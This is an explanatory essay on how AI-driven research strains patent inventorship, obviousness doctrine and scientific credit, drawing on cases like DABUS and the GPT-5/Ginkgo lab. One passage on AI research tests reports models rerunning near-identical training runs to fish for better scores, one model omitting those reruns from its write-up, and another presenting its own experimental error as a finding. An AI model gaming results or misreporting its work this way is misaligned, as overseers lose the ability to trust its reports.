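# AI-automated research and the strain on patents, scientific credit and prizes

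## What do patents, priority and prizes reward, and what can AI now do in research?

Patents, scientific credit and prizes are the main ways modern societies reward discovery. A patent lets an inventor keep competitors from using an invention for a limited time. Scientific credit goes to the first researcher to publish a finding and leads to citations, prizes and jobs, but it doesn't confer ownership. These rewards developed when discoveries came from people, usually after years of work. AI systems now do some of that work, in certain fields faster than experts and for far less money. Lawyers, economists and scientists disagree about which of the rules still make sense.

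### The patent bargain

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It applies only in the country or region that issued it, usually for up to 20 years from the application date. It does not give the owner the right to use the invention, so someone who patents a better battery electrode may still need permission from whoever owns an earlier patent on the battery itself. This matters when many owners hold patents on parts of one product.

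In return, the inventor has to explain the invention in public. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so rivals can learn from them early and use the invention freely once the patent expires. An inventor who dislikes these terms can instead keep a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential. A secret may last indefinitely, but it does not protect against a competitor who works out the same thing independently or by taking the product apart. Companies therefore tend to patent what a buyer could analyse, such as the structure of a drug, and to keep their manufacturing processes secret.

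To earn a patent, an invention must be new, meaning that nothing in the prior art (everything publicly known before the application) already contains it. It must also be non-obvious, or in European terms involve an "inventive step", which means that it would not have been obvious at the relevant date to the skilled person, an imaginary worker of ordinary skill in the field. An examiner can often settle novelty by comparing documents, but non-obviousness requires a judgement about what this imaginary worker would have thought of. Non-obviousness is the more important requirement because it stops people from owning steps that ordinary workers would soon have taken anyway.

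The application must also name an inventor, and nearly every country that has ruled on the question requires that inventor to be human. American law bases inventorship on conception, which means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Paying for the laboratory or carrying out another person's instructions does not make someone an inventor.

Finally, the application has to teach a skilled person how to make and use everything the inventor claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to a class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies because Amgen had described 26 of them and left others to find the rest by trial and error.

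### Why economists put up with patents

Patents raise prices, and economists usually give three reasons for accepting that cost. The best known is that patents induce invention. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a product that then costs $1 a unit to make. If rivals can copy it at once, competition pushes the price down towards $1 and the company never recovers its $100 million. Foreseeing this, the company does not start. William Nordhaus analysed the trade-off in a 1969 book on invention and growth. Each added year of protection encourages some further invention but also makes buyers pay more for inventions that would have existed anyway. On this reasoning, the protection an invention deserves depends on what it cost to develop.

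Patents are also supposed to persuade inventors to publish what they would otherwise keep secret. This argument has always been weaker, and it applies only to inventions that could have been kept secret. In a 1990s survey of American manufacturers by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, firms in most industries rated secrecy and a head start above patents as ways to protect their inventions. Some gave the duty to disclose as a reason for not applying for patents.

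Patents can also encourage investment after the invention. In 1977 the law professor Edmund Kitch compared them to claims on mineral land. A prospector with a secure claim can spend money digging without fear that others will rush in once the ore appears, and a patent on a promising molecule gives the same security to the company that pays to test it. Critics answer that an early, broad patent also lets its owner leave the invention undeveloped, and shuts out others who would have developed it faster or in a better direction. The two sides disagree about whether development goes better under one coordinating owner or several rivals, and the answer seems to differ by industry.

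### Credit without ownership

Nobody can patent a theorem or a law of nature, and most academic scientists work under other rules, chiefly priority, which gives credit to whoever makes a result public first. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of priority in 1957. He had noticed how often great scientists quarrelled over who came first, most famously Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. He thought vanity a poor explanation, since modest people fought too and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in. Merton argued that originality is the highest value in science, and that the only property scientists have in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. They have to make the discovery public to get that recognition. Some early scientists looked for ways to claim a discovery without disclosing it. Galileo announced the phases of Venus in an anagram, which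 fixed the date of his claim without telling his rivals what he had seen. Journals later gave scientists a better way to establish priority by printing the date on which a paper arrived.

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave an economic explanation of the priority rule in 1994. Whoever pays for research cannot see how hard or how well a scientist is working, and usually cannot judge the result either. Other scientists can. If they give credit only to whoever is first, the funder gets a competent judgment of the work and the scientist has a reason to publish quickly and in full. This is harsh on the runner-up, who gets almost nothing, but a second discovery of the same fact adds little for everyone else. The rule also leads people to hide work in progress from competitors. Because a researcher can spend years on a problem and come second, universities pay a salary, largely for teaching, and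 recognition is the part of the reward that varies with success.

Researchers gain recognition through authorship, citations, prizes and jobs. Authorship identifies who did the work and who is responsible for it. Citations acknowledge earlier results, and administrators can count them. Most prizes, like the Nobel, honour work already done, but some set a target in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. Jobs matter most to researchers themselves. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that decisions about hiring, promotion and grants both judge past work and predict what the person will be able to do next. A publication record can serve both purposes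 only if the person did the work it lists.

### Finding, validating, bringing to market

Research that leads to something useful passes through three stages, and in the case of penicillin different people did each one. Alexander Fleming provided the candidate idea in 1928, when he noticed that a mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford did the validation, which means testing whether a candidate is true, safe and useful. They purified the substance and treated their first patients in 1941. American companies and government laboratories then took about three more years to produce it in quantity. The sequence is shorter in mathematics, where someone finds a proof, others check it, and there may be no product to sell.

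Patents, priority and prizes mostly reward the initial discovery. A drug company typically files its patent when it has the molecule, before any trial in patients, so the 20-year term runs during the trials. Priority goes to the person who first announces an effect, and someone who carefully repeats the experiment and confirms it seldom becomes famous. There are exceptions, such as Florey and Chain, who developed penicillin into a usable drug and shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Fleming, its discoverer. But on the whole, the rules are suited to a world where good candidates are scarce and come from people whom money or fame can motivate.

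The ability to make discoveries was never quite as scarce as that implies. Merton himself collected hundreds of cases in which several people made the same discovery independently, often within a few years of one another. Still, each of those people had spent years learning the field, and nobody could quickly train another.

### What AI had made cheap by late 2026

Machines have long done parts of science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that in the 2000s formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its estimates. King argues that software can now automate each component of science individually, and that the remaining difficulty is joining them together. He says people are still better at some tasks, including working with physical materials and identifying questions that are important rather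 than merely tractable.

The most careful measurement of the finding stage is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares models with human experts at designing AI research experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It uses eight new problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test could only describe experiments in words. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code and reported the results, so that programming skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, gave each problem to at least two of them under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

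The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, salary included. Since December 2025 the leading models' score has doubled about every three months, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. The quality of the final answers, regardless of how much computing they took, has doubled roughly every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent acceleration therefore comes from a faster fall in the computing time needed to reach a given answer.

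The models also help people who work with them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the independent AI evaluator METR, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI, so it measured the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total contribution of AI.

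TasteVal's problems suited AI models because each had a fast, reliable score and someone else had already chosen the question. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance, and the experts in the comparison had known the rule. They also had a model sort 540 submitted solutions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined published parts, some altered a part, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human solutions contained none either (72% were combinations), so the finding may reflect the problems as much as the models. It still matters for patents, because whether a combination of known parts is obvious is one of the oldest disputes in patent law.

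*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harsher test of originality by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training technique, to compare with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The bar was high because Epoch had picked a human success, and plenty of human teams with the same budget would have missed it too. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its result, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty.

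Mathematics looks different. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). This must be partly because mathematicians can now write formal proofs, in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. A model searching for a proof gets reliable feedback on each attempt, and once it succeeds, people have little left to verify except that the formal statement matches what they meant.

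The models do worse when nobody supplies the question or the score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports Epoch AI's latest test of those two models and four others on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

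Epoch had run an earlier round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and study planning. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt without help. The leading models did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended work, such as designing an informative experiment and interpreting the results. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading that as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the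 models it was studying. Hong and her co-authors would have rejected or sent back every output had a colleague submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

That misread experiment was a failure of validation, and the same weakness appeared in other tests. The best human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Owen and Bye found the more serious problem that both models they tested reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Somebody then had to check everything, which reduces the savings from using AI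 to find candidates.

Outside computing, validation also means physical work. Robotic laboratories can pick, run and analyse experiments of a defined kind, and better predictions may improve the choice of drugs to trial. But a heart drug trial still has to run until enough participants have had heart attacks to show whether the drug works. Bringing the drug to market then requires what economists call complementary assets, the things besides an idea that a firm needs to profit from it, such as factories, sales channels and regulatory approvals. None of the 2026 tests measured whether AI has made those cheaper.

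## Can anyone hold a patent on an invention an AI made?

A company usually wants a patent before paying for trials and factories. But on the usual reading of US law, no one can hold a valid patent on an invention whose central idea came from an AI system, with little or no human conception, because a patent needs a human inventor. Examiners seldom ask how an invention came about, so applicants may get such patents anyway. The issue tends to come up years later, when the owner sues a competitor and the competitor tries to invalidate the patent.

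### Why the inventor has to be human

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built a system called DABUS, which he says independently invented a food container with a fractal surface that helps with insulation and stacking, and a flashing light for search-and-rescue emergencies. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on both and named DABUS as the sole inventor. According to R&D World, he argued that naming himself would be a materially false statement to the government because he had contributed nothing to the conception.

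In 2020 the US Patent and Trademark Office refused to accept an AI as the inventor on a patent application, and a district court upheld the refusal. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears nearly all American patent cases, also upheld it in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had already held that this word ordinarily means a human being, and the Federal Circuit found no sign that Congress meant anything else here. It did not decide whether a machine can invent, or whether patents can cover the more common case of "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI".

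A human inventor must also have conceived the invention. In the leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), scientists at a drug company had decided that the compound AZT should work against HIV and sent it to government laboratories for testing. The Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the inventions before the results came back, and that the government scientists had only confirmed them. The court said conception requires a "specific, settled idea", meaning a particular solution rather than a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive experimentation. Posing a problem or confirming an answer therefore doesn't count as conception, and those are the tasks people most often keep when they work with a capable AI.

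In chemistry and biology, sometimes nobody can say what a substance is, or whether it will work, until an experiment succeeds. Courts make an exception in these cases and treat the successful experiment as the moment of conception.

### Two tests from the patent office

The US patent office first explained how examiners should treat inventions to which both a person and an AI system contributed in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It adopted the test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide who counts as a co-inventor. Under the Pannu factors, a person must contribute significantly to the conception (or, in the unpredictable fields just described, to the successful experiment), the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what was already known. The office applied these factors even to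 one person working alone with an AI, treating the AI like a human collaborator except that the applicant could not name it as an inventor.

The office gave examples of what might count as a significant contribution by a person. Giving an AI a problem was not enough, but writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising that an output was valuable was not necessarily enough, especially if any skilled worker would have seen its value. Running a successful experiment on the output might qualify, as might training an AI for the specific problem, but owning or overseeing the system did not. The office applied the test separately to each claim (a numbered statement defining what the patent covers). If no person had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

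In November 2025, under a new director, the office withdrew all of this guidance. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. They may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. The Pannu factors now apply only to joint inventorship between people. For one person working with an AI, the examiner asks only whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, attribute the change to a new administration, since the court decisions behind both texts are the same. They compare it to a "point of emphasis" in sport, when officials enforce the same rules with a different focus.

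Read literally, the new test is harder for a lone inventor to meet. In 2024 a significant contribution was enough, even if the AI supplied the rest. Now the person must have had every element of the claimed invention in mind, since there is no human co-inventor to supply the missing ones. In practice, applicants probably have an easier time. The patent office has always presumed that the named inventors are the real ones, but in 2024 it also told examiners to weigh any evidence to the contrary. It has since dropped that instruction.

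The office did not explain in 2025 what should happen when the human's conception is incomplete or missing. Sterne Kessler, an American patent law firm whose lawyers wrote a 2026 article on the subject in the law review *IDEA*, objects that the office merged two questions, who conceived the invention and who may lawfully be named as the inventor. Calling the AI a tool settles only who may be named.

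Courts don't have to follow the patent office's guidance. The 2024 notice included a disclaimer that it lacked the force of law, and the 2025 text is also a policy for examiners, which a later administration can replace. American judges had not taken a position on the office's approach by mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. Thaler's case could not settle the matter because he insisted he had conceived nothing.

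### Who conceived GPT-5's recipes?

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published an experiment that shows how hard the line is to draw. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. The aim was to make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The reaction mixture has dozens of possible ingredients. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, each with its own recipe. Robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. In six months the system tested about 36,000 recipes. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the previous best, from the laboratory of the Stanford bioengineer Michael Jewett.

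People did much of this work. They chose the problem and the target, listed the ingredients GPT-5 could use, and wrote software that rejected designs the robots could not carry out. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that humans set the objective and the guardrails while GPT-5 handled the details of experimental design. Before the fourth of the six rounds, Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and Jewett's own paper. Performance then jumped, but because they made these changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

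R&D World reports that nobody filed for a patent on the work. Suppose Ginkgo had filed for one, with three claims covering the checking software, the cheapest recipe, and the use of adenosine to replace part of a costlier ingredient.

The software is easy. Ginkgo's employees wrote it, Smith and colleagues list them by name, and those people conceived it under either test.

The recipe is a harder case. The people running the experiment had fixed the amounts of cell extract and DNA, but GPT-5 chose the amounts of ingredients such as ribose (77.4 millimolar) and nicotinamide (3.1 millimolar). Under the 2024 test, Ginkgo could not rely on having set the goal, or on having noticed that the recipe worked, since the measurements made that obvious. One stronger argument would have been that its staff had prepared the improved cell extract, which would help if the claim covered that extract. Another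 would have been that they had run by hand the test-tube reactions behind the $422 figure, since the office accepted that a successful experiment could sometimes be a significant contribution.

Under the 2025 test, a patent depends on whether any person had a settled idea of the recipe. No one did before the experiments, but afterwards a Ginkgo scientist could read the recipe off a screen and describe it exactly. If a human colleague had devised it, that scientist would not be an inventor, because learning another person's idea is not conceiving it. If an ordinary screening machine had produced it, the scientist who recognised its value would have a fair claim, because no one else could have had the idea. The office treats GPT-5 like the screening machine, which seems to favour Ginkgo. But a court could just as easily hold that reading an answer is not conceiving it, even if a machine produced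 the answer.

Ginkgo's weakest claim is to adenosine, one of more than 20 ingredients that GPT-5 itself proposed adding. The staff only asked for a ranked list and bought what suppliers had. In the last round, recipes with adenosine gave a median yield about twice that of recipes without it, though the recipes differed in other ways too. The general idea and the quantities both came from the model, and a person who approves a purchase has not conceived anything. Under the 2024 test, Ginkgo would probably have had to cancel the claim. An examiner following the 2025 text would probably not ask how the invention was conceived.

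Both of the chemical claims might instead fail for obviousness. Jewett told *Nature* that GPT-5's recipe was "broadly similar" to his own.

### Can one claim sink the whole patent?

A case about deck railings has made patent lawyers worry more about this. Fortress Iron, an American company, designed its railing panels with help from two employees of a Chinese firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, but named only its own people on the patents. When it sued a competitor, it conceded that Lin and Huang were co-inventors. The law allows an owner to correct such a mistake, but a court can do so only after notifying everyone concerned. Fortress found Lin, but Huang had left his employer years earlier and nobody could trace him. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (April 2026), the Federal Circuit held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct it, and Fortress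 lost its patents.

AI had no part in the case, but Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, connects it to AI inventions. Huang might have been found, but if evidence in a lawsuit shows that an AI conceived the invention, the owner has no lawful inventor to name in place of the wrong one and apparently cannot save the patent. Nixon Peabody goes further and calls a claim with no human inventor a "poison pill" that could invalidate the other claims, including those that people conceived.

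That reading has some support. The court struck down the patents even though the people named on them were real inventors, and it rejected Fortress's argument that naming at least one was enough. But Fortress had left out a person the law required it to name. An AI is not an "individual" under *Thaler*, so a patent that names every human contributor arguably leaves nobody out, and only the claim without a human inventor should fail. The patent office's 2024 remedy was to cancel or amend the claim, which is closer to this narrower view. No court has chosen between the two readings.

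A challenger also needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn an issued patent, because courts presume it valid, as IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) explains. If the records are too thin to show who conceived the invention, they are probably also too thin to show that the named inventor did not. This protects the patent owner less before a lawsuit, when a buyer or licensee is deciding what the patent is worth and can offer less. Atamewan's *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (2026) argues that valuers should price uncertainty about attribution as a separate risk.

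### Other countries

Thaler filed in many countries and lost in almost all of them. The European Patent Office, the UK, China, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan turned him down. Japan's Supreme Court also ruled against him, holding that the patent law presumes the inventor is a natural person, according to a French news report, *L'IA ne peut pas être mentionnée comme inventeur*. South Africa granted the patent, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the legal requirements, so the grant is weak evidence of what South African judges would decide.

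Practice varies more than these results suggest. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, explain that the European Patent Office checks that the applicant has named a natural person, but not whether that person invented anything. Other bodies handle disputes over who the inventor was. Under American law, an inventor must have contributed to the claims, whereas Japan's patent office also counts contributions to the description and drawings.

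German and Swiss courts have been the most willing to accept a human as the inventor. Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler's application name him as the inventor "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler told R&D World that nobody had asked him whether this was correct, and that DABUS does not work by prompting. In June 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court indicated that a person who supplied training data, influenced the AI's processing and recognised the result as patentable could be named as the inventor. An American court that took the same view would probably accept Ginkgo's scientists as inventors of the recipe.

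### The temptation to overstate the human part

These rules give applicants a reason to exaggerate what people did. Most countries don't require applicants to explain how they arrived at an invention. When a company leaves out a human co-inventor, that person can complain or sue, and the threat keeps companies fairly honest. Shchetynin and colleagues observe that this check is missing when the inventor is an AI, because an AI has no legal rights and cannot bring a claim. A competitor who has been sued over the patent is the most likely to expose the exaggeration, but most patents never reach court.

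Competitors can look for evidence of AI inventorship in a company's public statements, however, because companies often want to credit their AI publicly. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "designed batches of experiments" and "identified low-cost reaction compositions" that humans had not tested. If Ginkgo had patented the recipe, a defendant's lawyer would have started with that page. Crowell & Moring already advises companies accused of infringement to ask in litigation how the patent owner used AI. Naming someone who did not conceive the invention doesn't fix the problem. In a separate article, Sterne Kessler warns that it adds a second defect, and that a court might refuse to enforce the patent if the owner knowingly misled the patent office.

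Nearly every law firm therefore now advises keeping records of who contributed what while the work is going on. IPWatchdog recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution, not the goal, and explaining plainly what the AI did. When a person's contribution was choosing among an AI's suggestions, the company should keep the rejected options, which companies usually throw away, and the reasons for rejecting them, because an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has shown an understanding of the invention. Nixon Peabody adds that a specific prompt is better evidence than a vague one. Asking an AI to find the genes that meet stated conditions in a named set of patients' data shows more human thought than asking it to find possible cancer treatments.

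Good records don't always help the owner, though. Prompts and outputs can prove that a person worked hard with an AI without proving that the person conceived anything. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 kept its own laboratory notebook, with its reading of the data, its hypotheses and its reasons for trying each ingredient. The notebook documents the inventive process better than most human teams do, but it mostly records the model's reasoning. A company in that position may keep the recipe as a trade secret and never test whether it can be patented. But typing a secret into a public chatbot can compromise it, and leaves a record that an opponent can obtain.

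### Making the courts decide

In research carried out at the University of Turin, Shchetynin, Usta and Khan propose an organised experiment to settle how much a person must contribute for an invention to be patentable, rather than waiting for a lawsuit. Companies, universities, patent offices and others would choose inventions that reflect how researchers now use AI and file patent applications on them to obtain rulings, which could include decisions within a patent office. Applicants would then know beforehand which inventions were worth filing, and the participants could compare what patent offices and courts consider a human contribution with what people in industry think.

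The DABUS cases were a test of this kind, run without charge by lawyers in the Artificial Inventor Project. They established that an applicant may not name a machine as the inventor. They left open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler claimed to have contributed nothing. A better set of test cases would vary the person's contribution. However, patent offices that take applicants at their word would grant most of these applications without a ruling, unless the applicants disclosed how little they had done and invited a refusal. The cases would also be slow. Nearly four years passed between Thaler's American filing and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear him in April 2023, so a ruling on GPT-5's part in an invention could arrive after people have stopped using GPT-5.

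Legislators could instead change the rule to allow AI systems to be named as inventors. The strongest argument for doing so, which Thaler himself made, is that the public record should show where an invention came from, and a law that forbids the true answer encourages people to give false ones. Professional bodies disagree about whether the true answer is ever an AI. When the patent office asked for comments in 2023, the American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that people still make the core inventive decisions. The international federation of patent attorneys, FICPI, thought AI was becoming creative enough to make patentable contributions when a human had only pointed it at a problem. The results at Ginkgo fit FICPI's description better, at least for adenosine.

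Naming an AI as an inventor would create other problems, because an inventor is the patent's original owner, signs an oath and can testify about the work, and an AI can legally do none of these. The patent office also argued in 2024 that patents exist to encourage people, and that granting them on inventions made without human ingenuity could block people from using ideas they would otherwise build on. Volpe Koenig, another American law firm, warns people who want to list ChatGPT as an inventor now that if the AI really is a joint inventor, every patent that leaves it out has an error, which *Thaler* makes impossible to correct. Recognizing AI inventors in principle, without changing the statute, could therefore invalidate patents.

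Sterne Kessler's lawyers propose to remove the question by amending the Patent Act. Applications would no longer have to name inventors or include their oaths, and whoever owned the invention could file. Validity would depend on ownership and on how well the applicant had explained the invention. They rejected the alternative of only forbidding challenges based on AI inventorship, because applicants could then exaggerate the human contribution without risk. They see no constitutional obstacle, since the Federal Circuit decided *Thaler* on the wording of the statute. There may still be one, because the Constitution empowers Congress to secure rights to "Inventors" and no court has decided whether an owner who invented nothing can take an inventor's place. Their plan would also make inventions from people and machines equally patentable, which is a good idea only if machine-made inventions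 need patents.

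## What counts as obvious when every researcher can use a capable AI?

A patent with a proper human inventor can still fail because the invention was obvious. Examiners reject claims for obviousness more than for any other reason. It accounted for 39% of the American patent office's rejections in the year to February 2024, according to Oppenheimer's *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem*. Examiners judge obviousness by what the imaginary skilled person could have done, however the inventor actually worked. Real skilled workers now use AI models to solve problems. If the imaginary one may do so too, ideas that once took an expert months might no longer be patentable, even for people who invent without AI.

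### The test as it stands

The American test for obviousness comes from *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a Supreme Court case about a plough clamp. A judge decides whether the invention would have been obvious to a worker of ordinary skill in the field, based on what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and how much skill such a worker had. The Court also let judges weigh evidence from outside the technology, such as commercial success, a long-standing need in the industry, or the failure of others to meet that need. It gave no formula for reaching the decision. Graham had moved the plough's shank from above a hinge plate to below it so that its whole length could flex, and the justices thought a worker who wanted more flex would immediately have thought to do the same.

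The skilled person has ordinary ability but complete knowledge of the field's prior art. In a decision from the same year, a court pictured an inventor in a workshop with every earlier document hanging on the walls. Courts assess the skilled person's ability by looking at the field's problems and the earlier solutions to them, how fast the field moves, how sophisticated its technology is and how educated its workers are.

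For years the Federal Circuit limited what the skilled person could do with all that knowledge. Anyone arguing that it was obvious to combine two old documents had to find a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. The Supreme Court rejected this as too rigid in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor on its support. Adjustable pedals, pedal sensors and computer-controlled throttles all existed already, and the Court held the combination obvious. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". It also approved "obvious to try" reasoning. If there is pressure to solve a problem and only a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them, and the one that works as expected is probably not an invention. Lawyers still argue over how far judges may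 rely on common sense. *The 'Captain Obvious' Approach, Part Two* (McDavit, 2026) uses that nickname for recent Federal Circuit opinions, the latest being *In re Netlist* in November 2026.

The skilled person must also have had a reasonable expectation of success, which is less than certainty but more than hope. In *In re Kubin* (2009), the Federal Circuit refused a patent on a human gene because scientists already knew the protein it produced and had well-known, reliable methods for using the protein to find the gene. The court also warned judges about challengers who throw "metaphorical darts" at a board of possible combinations and then claim that the combination they hit was obvious.

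Judges have to decide whether an invention was obvious as of the filing date, even if the lawsuit comes ten years later. They must disregard their knowledge of the invention and of everything that has happened since then.

The European Patent Office uses a more structured method, the problem-solution approach. The examiner picks the closest earlier document, identifies what the invention achieves beyond it, and restates that achievement as a technical problem without hinting at the solution. The examiner then decides whether the skilled person, starting from that document, *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether they *could* have. The office assumes that the skilled person has the normal means for routine work and experiments in the field. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for much of the European Union, takes what lawyers call a "holistic approach". Cossu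 (2026), in *Inventive step at the UPC*, argues that this departs from the patent office's practice and increases the risk of hindsight.

### The argument that everything becomes obvious

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's DABUS litigation, made the best-known version of the argument in 2019, in an article called "Everything Is Obvious". Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, restates it in order to answer it, partly through a conversation between two friends on a sailboat. Their reasoning comes down to six steps:

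1. The skilled person has the tools that workers in the field ordinarily use.
2. Workers in many fields now ordinarily use capable AI models.
3. So the skilled person has a capable AI model.
4. Given a problem and the prior art, such a model can produce the inventions that people try to patent.
5. Whatever a skilled person would produce with ordinary tools and ordinary effort is obvious.
6. As models improve, this becomes true of nearly every invention, and almost nothing is patentable.

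Courts already accept step 1, that the skilled person has the field's usual tools. The decision in *Kubin* depended on reliable laboratory methods being available, and in *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007) the Federal Circuit accepted that work could be routine even if it took a lot of time and money. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a study of drug patents, reads Judge Stark's 2025 opinion in *AliveCor v. Apple* as giving the skilled person machine learning too.

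That reading goes beyond what the case decided. AliveCor had patented a way for a smartwatch to detect irregular heartbeats, and some of its claims added only that a machine-learning algorithm did the detecting. Two earlier papers, from 1997 and 2012, had already applied machine learning to heart signals. AliveCor's claims required no particular algorithm, so Apple only had to show that using machine learning in general would have been obvious. The algorithm was part of the product, and nobody suggested that the skilled person would have used one to think of the product. The court also agreed that the skilled person needed no advanced knowledge of machine learning. The case makes it harder to patent a known idea by adding "with AI", but it doesn't decide whether the skilled person may ask a model for ideas.

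The patent office's position on inventors is probably better support for step 1. The office compares AI to laboratory equipment, which makes it easier for an applicant to say that a human conceived the invention. But if AI is ordinary laboratory equipment, the skilled person has it too, so an applicant who relies on the comparison may find it harder to show that the invention wasn't obvious.

Step 2, that workers ordinarily use AI, has to be proved for the relevant field and date. Answering a patent office consultation in 2024, the drug company Amgen argued that a person with AI has extraordinary skill, and the American drug industry's trade association called AI drug discovery recent and highly experimental. Those descriptions will fit fewer laboratories each year, but they will still matter in later disputes. A court ruling in 2032 on a patent filed in 2024 has to judge what was obvious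 in 2024.

There is a good argument for Ni's view that slow adoption shouldn't keep AI out of the analysis. The skilled person is presumed to know everything public, including any published model with downloadable weights, however few people use it. Widespread use would then bear on whether an ordinary worker would have thought of using the model and expected it to work. But that question is usually the one in dispute, so a challenger who cannot show common use will often lose anyway.

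Step 3 leaves open which model the skilled person has. Olga Gurgula, a legal scholar, would supply the best one available, following an English judgment that treated a skilled team as having the best equipment. Courts would then not have to work out which model is average. Ni objects that American law sets the standard at ordinary skill, and that the rule would punish the owner of the best model, since a court would treat whatever that model found as obvious. Other scholars would allow only an uncreative model that someone has already published, which is hard to reconcile with the "ordinary creativity" that *KSR* attributes to the skilled person. The most natural reading of the statute gives the skilled person the model that a typical worker in the field would have used on the filing date. In many fields that now means an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, and in a few it means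 specialised software.

### How many tries does the skilled person get?

Whether a model can produce the invention (step 4) is harder to test than it looks, because the result depends on what someone asks the model and how many times.

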